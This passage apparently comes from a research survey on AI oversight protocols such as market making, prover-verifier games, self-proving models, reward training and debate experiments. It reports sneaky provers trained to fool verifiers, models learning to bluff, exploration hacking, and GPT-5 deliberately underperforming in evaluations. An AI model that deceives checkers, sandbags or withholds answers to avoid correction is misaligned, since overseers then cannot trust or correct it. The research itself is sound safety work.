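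3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two continue until the estimates stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

The adversary earns the size of the change that its argument causes. The predictor earns a score for each estimate under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper. If the person's final probability is *b*, an estimate of *p* scores

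*b* log *p* + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* = *b*. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which should then directly predict the belief a person would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay a dollar if some event happens. A trader who can also influence the event can profit by buying tickets, making the event more likely and waiting for the price to rise, or by betting against the event and making it less likely. A stable price therefore already reflects everything such a trader could do. Here the event is the person's final answer, and the trader can influence it only by arguing.

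Suppose the expert begins 95% confident that the contract has no bad clause, but clause 612 is bad. A predictor with little training also gives a probability of 95%. The adversary then names clause 612. The predictor predicts that this will change the expert's mind and lowers its probability to 1%, so the adversary earns 0.94. After training on many such contracts, the predictor would give a low probability at the start, which leaves the adversary nothing to gain. To do this, it has to detect that the contract contains a clause an adversary could expose.

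Now suppose that clause 612 is sound but oddly worded, and that after hearing all the arguments on both sides the expert would still be 80% confident that it is a mistake, so the expert's final probability that the contract is flawless is 20%. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 20% scores −0.50 on average, while a prediction of 99%, which is much closer to the truth, scores −3.69. A predictor that understands the expert better will therefore give the wrong answer more reliably.

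Market making therefore rewards the truth only when people come to believe it. Payment under Brier's rule has the same weakness, but random sampling limits its effect. In market making, the adversary chooses what the expert sees, so one clause that the expert misjudges is enough for a false answer to be rewarded.

Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may be more convincing than true ones, and suggests cross-examination as a partial remedy. In a later round, the adversary could question a saved copy of itself, expose an earlier lie and earn a reward for the change this causes. This helps only with lies that questioning can expose. If some new argument can always change the expert's mind again, there may also be no settled belief to predict.

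Both models also have to be *myopic*, which here means that each tries to improve only its score for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could argue the expert's confidence down to 50% and back up to 95% before citing clause 612. If the predictor followed each move, the adversary would earn 1.84 instead of 0.94. A predictor that planned ahead might try to make the expert easier to predict. Hubinger would have people inspect both models for signs of planning, with the predictor's help. Hubinger expects this to be easier than inspecting debaters, because any planning across steps in market making would be a warning sign. Debaters have to plan within a debate, so an inspector would need to work out how far ahead they were planning.

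A commenter on the post argued that market making is also less efficient than debate. For example, if people have to find the sum of 1,000 numbers and each argument can add only two, debaters can settle the answer in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list. In market making, the person has to work out the total from the arguments alone. They have no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the arguments must include about a thousand additions. By the commenter's comparison, debate can handle problems in PSPACE, but market making is limited to those in NP. The adversary could shorten its argument by citing the predictor's own answers for smaller sums, but the person would then have to trust a model that is still in training, and circular support, as with clauses 40 and 612, would become possible again.

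Nobody has properly tested the incentives. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, got existing language models to play both roles but left out the training step. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, also prompted models without training them, and used no human judge. One copy of a model gave a judgement and a probability, and another argued against it. They stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The paper then compared the accuracy of the final judgement with that of the first.

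Across five tests of factual, ethical and everyday reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3 models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average. OpenAI's models changed by −1 to +2.7 points on average, and its two open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five tests. These changes are measured against a model's first attempt, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies argued in good faith, although the method is meant to cope with an adversary that may not.

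### A checker that learns from lies

A *prover-verifier game* is played by two neural networks, with no person involved during play. *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games* (Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse, 2021) introduced the idea. The prover sees a problem and sends one message, and it earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. The verifier earns a reward for deciding correctly. Because the verifier is a neural network, it has to learn what a good proof looks like.

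What the prover and verifier learn to do depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose 60% of contracts have a bad clause, the prover always argues that there is one, and the verifier cannot find it alone. If the prover commits first, it can say "there is a bad clause" about every contract without naming any. The verifier's best reply is then to accept every time, which is what the prover wants, and be right in 60% of cases. If they choose at the same time, they can get stuck, with the prover sending nonsense because the verifier ignores its messages and the verifier ignoring them because they are nonsense. If the verifier commits first to accepting only when the prover names a clause that turns out to be bad, the prover has to find one. Paradise notes in the MIT lecture that the equilibria of this game match complete and sound proofs only when the verifier moves first.

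Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of this game to make a model's solutions easier for people to check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They had found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable, even when the answers were right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

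The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and problems with known answers, half for training the prover and half for the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. A larger prover learned to convince that verifier. Its instructions told it at random to be "helpful", and earn a reward for convincing correct solutions, or "sneaky", and earn one for convincing incorrect solutions.

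In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for the same problem and role. If the score was above average, the prover gained the difference when the solution fit its role, meaning correct for a helpful prover or incorrect for a sneaky one, and lost the difference otherwise. Solutions that scored at or below average earned −1. The next verifier trained on both the old and new misleading solutions.

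To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. Against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the three succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the initial one. Against a verifier trained with a thousandth, two of them succeeded until round four. Verifiers smaller than that made training unstable. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

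Over the rounds, human contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they judged the solutions of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. However, the helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

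This method does not assume that the prover is honest, since half of the prover's training rewards deception. It assumes that the verifier has trained on lies at least as convincing as those it will face, and that somebody knows the right answers during training. For contracts, developers might use ones that courts have already ruled on. The verifier has a good record against the attacks that the researchers tried, which is evidence of its average performance but does not guarantee that it will judge a particular solution correctly.

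### Checkers that can ask questions

The verifier in these games reads one message and decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions, so it must learn what to ask and when to believe the answers. The paper compares the following protocols by the hardest problems each could handle in theory.

| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Problems covered |
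|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One message, then a decision | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two, with the same reward | Many rounds, questioned separately | NEXP |

The last two protocols also have versions in which the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. This could stop someone from copying a valuable model by questioning it.

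Hammond and Adam-Day found that equilibria in the original game match valid proofs only under restrictions on how the players may behave. Their own theorem holds more generally because the players are scored on the worst case. A strategy for the prover and verifier is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier committing first. But training normally reduces the average error on a set of examples, which can easily omit a rare input that fools the verifier.

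In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. With one prover and many rounds, it became almost perfect at recognising matching pairs. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover to find its counterpart in the other. The other protocols brought no improvement, which they attribute mainly to how well this problem suits a conversation with a single prover.

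The second experiment was closer to practical use. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program did what a written description asked. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, which changed a median of seven characters. The provers were copies of the stronger GPT-4o. After eight rounds of training, every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and neural interactive proofs with one or two provers improved accuracy most, by around 11%. The two-prover version also had the smallest share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

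Part of this advantage probably came from a weak baseline. The training data included only conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly, which made the lone verifier reject too often. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. Every protocol then had fewer programs that it always misjudged, and debate did particularly well. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

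A learned checker might still offer a stronger guarantee than good average accuracy. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a "trustable" verifier as one that, for most problems of the kind it was trained on, accepts no false chain of reasoning, though it may reject some correct ones. A prover could not fool such a verifier on those problems by searching for a more persuasive argument, but it might succeed if it could also choose the problem.

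### A checker with a proof of its own

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. People write the verifier as an ordinary program and prove that it is sound. A *self-proving model* has to give an answer and prove to that program that the answer is right.

One example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 92 and 78, it is 2. To prove this, the model supplies −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 must divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. A model that wrongly answered 1 could not produce a valid proof, because it would need a sum equal to 1 and every such sum is even.

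Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the model:

- In *transcript learning*, an honest prover first talks to the verifier about many problems, and the model learns to reproduce its side of the accepted conversations. If honest proofs are hard to find, it may be possible to generate a proof first and build a problem around it.
- In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This needs no honest prover, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

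They tested both on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem. Models trained with them also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown. Verifier feedback was slow, taking four million iterations compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. (The text of the paper gives the result as 79.3%, and says that the feedback stage started from a model that could prove only 40% of its answers.)

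In the last row, about 960 of every 1,000 answers come with a valid proof, 26 are correct but unproved, and 14 are wrong. The verifier rejects all 14 wrong answers. The rate at which the model proves its answers is an average, and it could fall if users asked unfamiliar questions. The verifier's soundness covers every answer from any model. Users therefore have to assume something about the model to expect a proof, but they can believe the proof without any assumptions about the model.

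Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning works given enough examples, and that the number required grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. The proof makes a simplifying assumption about the shape of the training problem that does not generally hold for neural networks. If the assumption is false, the model may learn to prove fewer answers, but the verifier is just as sound.

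Training on automatic checks has since become very common, usually under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls it the dominant method for refining models after their initial training. Most of the checkers are much weaker than the one for common divisors. In the standard set-up, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines it, a program compares the model's output with a reference solution. This requires an answer that somebody already has, so the program can't help a user with a new question. The same paper uses these comparisons to train a model to judge its own answers, and finds that this alone makes the answers better. But a user who relies on such a judgement has to trust the model both to answer the question and to judge the answer.

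Paradise, one of the inventors of self-proving models, says that the verifiers in this kind of training have "rarely been provably sound". Sound checkers exist in software, where program verifiers can prove that code meets a formal specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trains models against such verifiers, but it also audits the code the models submit, and the audit can overrule the verifier. As with Lean proofs, people still have to check that the specification matches what they meant.

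## Do trained models respond to rewards as the theorems assume?

Rational proofs pay the prover and debates have a winner, but a language model has no use for money, so a training reward has to take the place of the payment or the win. In *reinforcement learning*, a program has the model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Azar and Micali's theorems hold for any process that outputs the answer with the highest average payment, so whether they apply to a trained model depends on whether training produces such a process.

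Anyone who relies on a model because of its rewards is assuming three separate things:

- True answers earn the highest average reward.
- Training produces a model that gives the answers with the highest average reward.
- The model goes on giving such answers after training, when people depend on them.

The theorems about rational proofs and debate show only that true answers earn the highest reward. They don't cover how training works or what a model does afterwards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour "incentivized" only if training makes it more likely, whether or not the model ever reasons about rewards.

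### A loss too small to notice

Suppose again that 970 of the contract's 1,000 clauses are sound, and compare a report of 1.00 with the true report of 0.97. In 97% of draws the expert reads a sound clause, and the false report earns $0.0018 more. In the other 3% it earns $0.1182 less. On average the false report earns $0.0018 less than the true one, but the difference on a single draw has a standard deviation of about two cents, more than eleven times the average difference.

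Averaging over *n* draws divides this noise by √*n*. The average loss equals one standard error after about 130 draws and two, a common minimum for telling an effect from chance, after about 520. If a share ε of the clauses is bad, reaching one standard error takes 4(1 − ε)/ε draws. With one bad clause in 1,000, that is almost 4,000 draws, or four times as many readings as checking the whole contract would take.

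These figures assume that the expert scores both reports on the same clause. If the expert drew a separate clause for each report, each report would need about 68,000 draws instead of 130. Training can spread the readings over many contracts, so the noise doesn't make learning impossible, but the readings would still take up the expert's time, which the method was supposed to save.

Multiplying every payment by the same factor increases the dollars lost by lying, but it doesn't help here because it multiplies the noise too. It has almost no effect in the standard form of *GRPO*, a widely used training method. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels almost all of the scaling.

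That division can even reverse which report a scoring rule favours. Suppose half of a group reports the true probability, 0.97, the other half reports 1.00, and the expert scores them all on the same clause. After the division, the higher-scoring half gets +1 and the other half gets −1, however small the difference was. The false report gets +1 in 97% of groups and −1 in 3%, for an average of +0.94. Training would push the model towards the false report, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. Leaving out the division avoids this.

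### Training with scoring rules

Brier's rule works as a training reward when errors are large. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence *q* that each answer was right. The reward was 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best to state *q* = *p*, for the same reason as the weather forecaster. Its average reward is then *p*², so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. This second result depends on the extra point for a right answer. Under Brier's rule alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The logarithmic rule has this flaw even with the extra point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, rated at 50%, would earn −0.19 on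 average, while a certainly wrong answer rated at 0% would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model did not always have the information it needed to answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

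| Reward in training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier's rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with Brier's rule, the model came close to the behaviour that earns the highest reward on the kind of question it had practised. Most of this was due to the reward, since asking the model trained only for right answers to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, however, the model trained with Brier's rule still had a calibration error of 0.21 and could be highly confident in several answers that contradicted each other.

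The contract is a harder case. In this scheme, a confidence that is off by 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.25 on average, while one that is off by 0.03, like the false report, lowers it by 0.0009. The model started with large errors, so correcting them raised its reward substantially.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. If 95% of the clauses in a model's drafts are sound, a model that reports 95% for every contract is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help find the bad contracts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). Calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set,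 but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence values the model outputs before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training can reinforce only values that the model outputs, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is at most proportional to how often the model outputs it. If a model outputs 0.95 in 99 out of 100 attempts, training hardly changes that, even if 0.95 is badly wrong. Giving the model examples with confidences spread across the whole range before reward training improved the results of all five reward-training methods they tested.

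Having a model write its confidence as text also adds noise, because the same model may write 90% on one attempt and 80% on the next. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the confidence from the relative probability the model gives to two reserved symbols. The training program can then calculate directly how to improve the score, without comparing sampled attempts. When the right answer is known, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also applies the scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum with less noise. Neither approach would remove the noise from the expert's random choice of a clause.

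### When training teaches a bluff

Chen, McCauley and Singh's scheme pays 50 cents for "all sound" and a dollar for naming a bad clause, so a prover loses much more by lying than it would under Brier's rule. But when there is a bad clause, a model that can name it less than half the time earns more on average by falsely saying "all sound".

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied how training responds to rewards of this kind. In one task, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. "Correct" always earns a reward of *b*, because no test can confirm it. "Buggy" earns *r* if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. When the function has a bug, "correct" is a bluff. If the model supplies a failing input with probability *p*, a simple comparison of expected rewards predicts that the model will stay honest when *pr*/*b* is above 1. For the contract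 payments, *p* must be above one-half.

They tested the prediction in seven conditions, using small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model always bluffing or, in the mathematics task, always claiming not to know. When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at finding evidence before it stopped trying.

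Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards on the logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95. One was given for evidence that passed the check. The other was given at random, as often as the starting model's evidence would have passed. In all four runs with the real check, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model's success rate in these runs rose from 77% to about 86%, which took the ratio above 1. All four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. Because the expected reward at the start was the same in both cases, comparing expected rewards at that point could not have predicted the different outcomes.

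As the models learned to answer "correct" for working programs, they also began to say it about buggy ones. This made honesty dip early in training even when the ratio was somewhat above 1. Much larger rewards for identifying bugs caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of working programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. So a larger penalty for one kind of wrong answer can make a model worse overall.

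Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding evidence generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs. At the same ratio, models trained without the generous phase ended between 20% and 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and calculate that including it would have changed the ratio needed for honesty.

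The bluffing models could still tell true cases from false ones, and training had mostly changed what they reported. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier that predicted which answer was true from the model's internal activity. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

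### Training two players at once

In a debate, the best behaviour for each player depends on what the other does, and training changes both players. Guan and Hou trained both players in prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and the other gives each subclaim a probability. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. They debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

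Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned after every round, using Brier's rule instead of the protocol's zero-sum payments. The prover learned once every five rounds, for about 20 updates in all. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

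The paper's abstract describes players that settle into degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the results mostly show players that failed to learn. A prover that has hardly changed has not learned that lying is rewarded. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. But they also list small models, short debates and noisy judging among the likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that an equilibrium theorem does not guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence about what capable models would learn.

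Theory gives some reasons to expect trouble even with ideal learners. Xinyi Chen and co-authors (not the Chens mentioned earlier) treated debate as a game that two players repeat many times. They gave efficient learning methods with *no regret*, meaning that a player's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If both players learn this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this analysis assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct and that the debaters never have to learn what convinces the judge.

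In their own model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges, and they learn from its verdicts. One example has a single question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the true answer, while after the weak one the judge accepts whatever the opponent says. An opponent facing the strong argument loses whatever it does, so all opponent strategies, including always agreeing, have the same worst-case losses. The first debater has a one in four chance of starting with the false answer and the weak argument. If its opponent always agrees, the first debater then wins every round and never learns the truth.

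Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses that an opponent could have avoided, which gives the opponent a reason to object. The first debater then gives a wrong answer at most one and a half times on average. But they also construct a case in which opposed debaters can get half of all the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that training cooperating debaters deserves more attention. This assumes too much about an untrusted system, because their cooperating debaters both try to help the judge learn the truth.

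Errors by the judge also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where the learner's error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. If the best cooperating learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*.

Harsher penalties do not necessarily make the players more honest either. Agarwal and colleagues adapt a model from the economics of law enforcement, in which a *solver* may cut corners and an *auditor* decides whether to check. In the contract example, let the auditor earn a dollar for catching a bad draft, pay 10 cents for each check and lose another 20 cents for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the share of good drafts is

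(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm) = 0.90/1.20 = 75%.

If the drafter gains 10 cents by cutting corners and being caught costs 50 cents, the auditor checks 20% of drafts. If we double the penalty to a dollar, the auditor checks only 10%, but the drafter is no more careful, and the share of good drafts stays at 75%.

Training need not settle at this balance. Once nearly every draft is good, checking is wasted effort, but if checking stops, low-effort drafts are rewarded again. Irving and colleagues described a similar cycle in debate in 2018.

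Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a program change the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets based on results on separate test problems. In a coding experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts in which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. They trained each version only once. On another set of problems, the solver again gave fewer wrong programs, but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems than a version trained with a fixed reward for correctness. The method also relies on tests that show which programs are right, and the expert has no comparable tests for the contract.

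### Models that hold back

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* discusses what else a developer would have to show before relying on a model whose training with human judges has gone well by every visible measure. Its example is an AI system that does AI research inside a sealed data centre. The system might work for 12 hours and send out a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

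The developer first needs evidence that the model did not avoid high-reward behaviour during training. The safety case calls this *exploration hacking*. Suppose both debaters are copies of a model that can recognise a bad indemnity clause, such as clause 612, but never points one out. The false claim that every clause is sound then wins. No debate rewards naming clause 612, so training can't make the model more likely to name it. Rewards level off and training appears to have reached an equilibrium, but the theorems do not apply because the opponent is passing up winning moves.

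Wang and colleagues' result about confidence shows the same limit in a model that isn't acting strategically. Training has little effect on an answer the model rarely tries, and none on one it never tries.

The safety case therefore requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the model is not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to provide them. One idea is to sample many attempts from a model that the developers trust, keep the best, and use the result to estimate how much more reward the untrusted model should be able to find. The developers would need to show only that little reward was left to gain, without having to define or detect scheming.

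Under the safety case, training also continues while the model is in use, because new tasks may differ from the old ones or the model may have behaved well only to avoid being changed. Debates would keep testing the model's answers, and the developers would retrain it after every *k* decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total harm beyond what a well-behaved system would do would grow no faster than *ρk*√*T* over *T* decisions, where *ρ* is the most harm that one decision can do.

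This is useful only if *ρ* is small. Even a low error rate doesn't help a client much if one of the errors is missing a ruinous clause in their contract. Continued training also doesn't help if a model withholds its best answers in every debate, because training can't reinforce answers the model never gives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that its own argument is not strong with current techniques.

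There is some evidence that models can underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did so to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. These results come from evaluations, so they do not show that GPT-5 deliberately underperformed in training.

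Models can also misjudge what earns a reward. OpenAI describes models that reason about whether they are being tested and what the test rewards. For example, a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow dangerous instructions. Such a model acts on its guess about the reward, so a theorem about the actual reward does not predict what it will do.

A high reward doesn't show why a model gave an answer. Suppose a model in training believes one answer but predicts that another will be rewarded. It might give the rewarded answer to earn the reward, or to stop training from changing some other part of its behaviour. The answer would be the same in both cases, but the model might act very differently after training depending on its reason.

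Anthropic reported that monitoring of its model Mythos 5.1 had found no deliberate underperformance. This is reassuring about the cases the monitors could recognise, but it doesn't guarantee that the model explores its best answers, because a model that never tries them may produce nothing a monitor could detect.

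## Does debate make weaker judges more accurate?

Most debate experiments involve no training. Researchers show a judge a debate between stronger debaters and count how often the judge picks the right answer. The researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge cannot answer alone. Some let the debaters read and quote a text that is hidden from the judge. Others choose judges who know little about the subject, or use a smaller AI model as the judge.

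Researchers also need something to compare debate with. The judge can answer alone or hear only one side, which is called *consultancy*. Usually, the researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. Suppose an AI system is right about nine clauses in ten when it gives its own opinion. An expert who always believed it would be right 90% of the time in ordinary use, but only 50% of the time in a consultancy experiment. A debate that raised the expert's accuracy to 75% would look like a success, even though believing the system would work better in ordinary use. *Open consultancy* avoids this problem by letting the consultant choose its answer, but it provides little evidence about how judges would do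 with a deceptive system.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. They would measure how strongly a protocol rewards truth over deception, much as the utility gap does for rational proofs. The two measures agree for debates with simultaneous statements but not for consultancy, so they consider it incorrect to compare debate with consultancy by judge accuracy. A comment on a forum post about an earlier debate study suggests the tougher test of training the consultant to be convincing and giving it a small bonus for being wrong. If the consultant still told the truth, that would clearly show that the protocol rewards honesty.

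### Hidden pixels and hidden stories

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, on images of handwritten digits. The debaters were search programs that saw the whole image, and the judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, and the right digit won 74.4% of the time.

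This experiment had no consultancy condition. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) adds one, with a judge that sees four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, the consultant's answers became less accurate as its search grew stronger, by 3.1% to 22.8% on six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed steady, but it never beat a consultant with no skill at choosing cells by more than 2.9%. When the judge trained on the evidence it would actually see, debate was about as good as consultancy. On the digits, judges that saw only the cells reached 95.8% accuracy with consultancy and at most 92.3% with debate. Much of the 2018 improvement may therefore not have required an opponent.

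In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and judges. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge could not see. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and the judge could stop at any time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, which were also longer. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant.

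Michael and colleagues also found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, while the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. They therefore expected more skilled speakers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

Khan and colleagues found this pattern with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also used hidden stories. People judging debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo were right 88% of the time, compared with 76% for consultancy and 60% without help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. But Julian Michael pointed out a weakness in this comparison in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Khan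 and colleagues' AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy close to 50% when half the consultants are lying.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with smaller AI models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend. Judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without hidden text, the results of the comparison with judges alone were mixed.

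The early studies agree that debate helps when the judge lacks a text that the debaters can quote. This is a limited kind of weakness, like that of an expert who could judge clause 612 but has not seen it. Quoting the clause settles the matter for that expert, but one who has read it and still cannot tell whether it is sound needs a different kind of help.

### Judges who already have an opinion

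Two newer studies used people who could have formed a view before the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

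Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

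The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final gap of nine points could also easily be due to chance, since there were only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so an expert panel for the contract might do best to vote separately.

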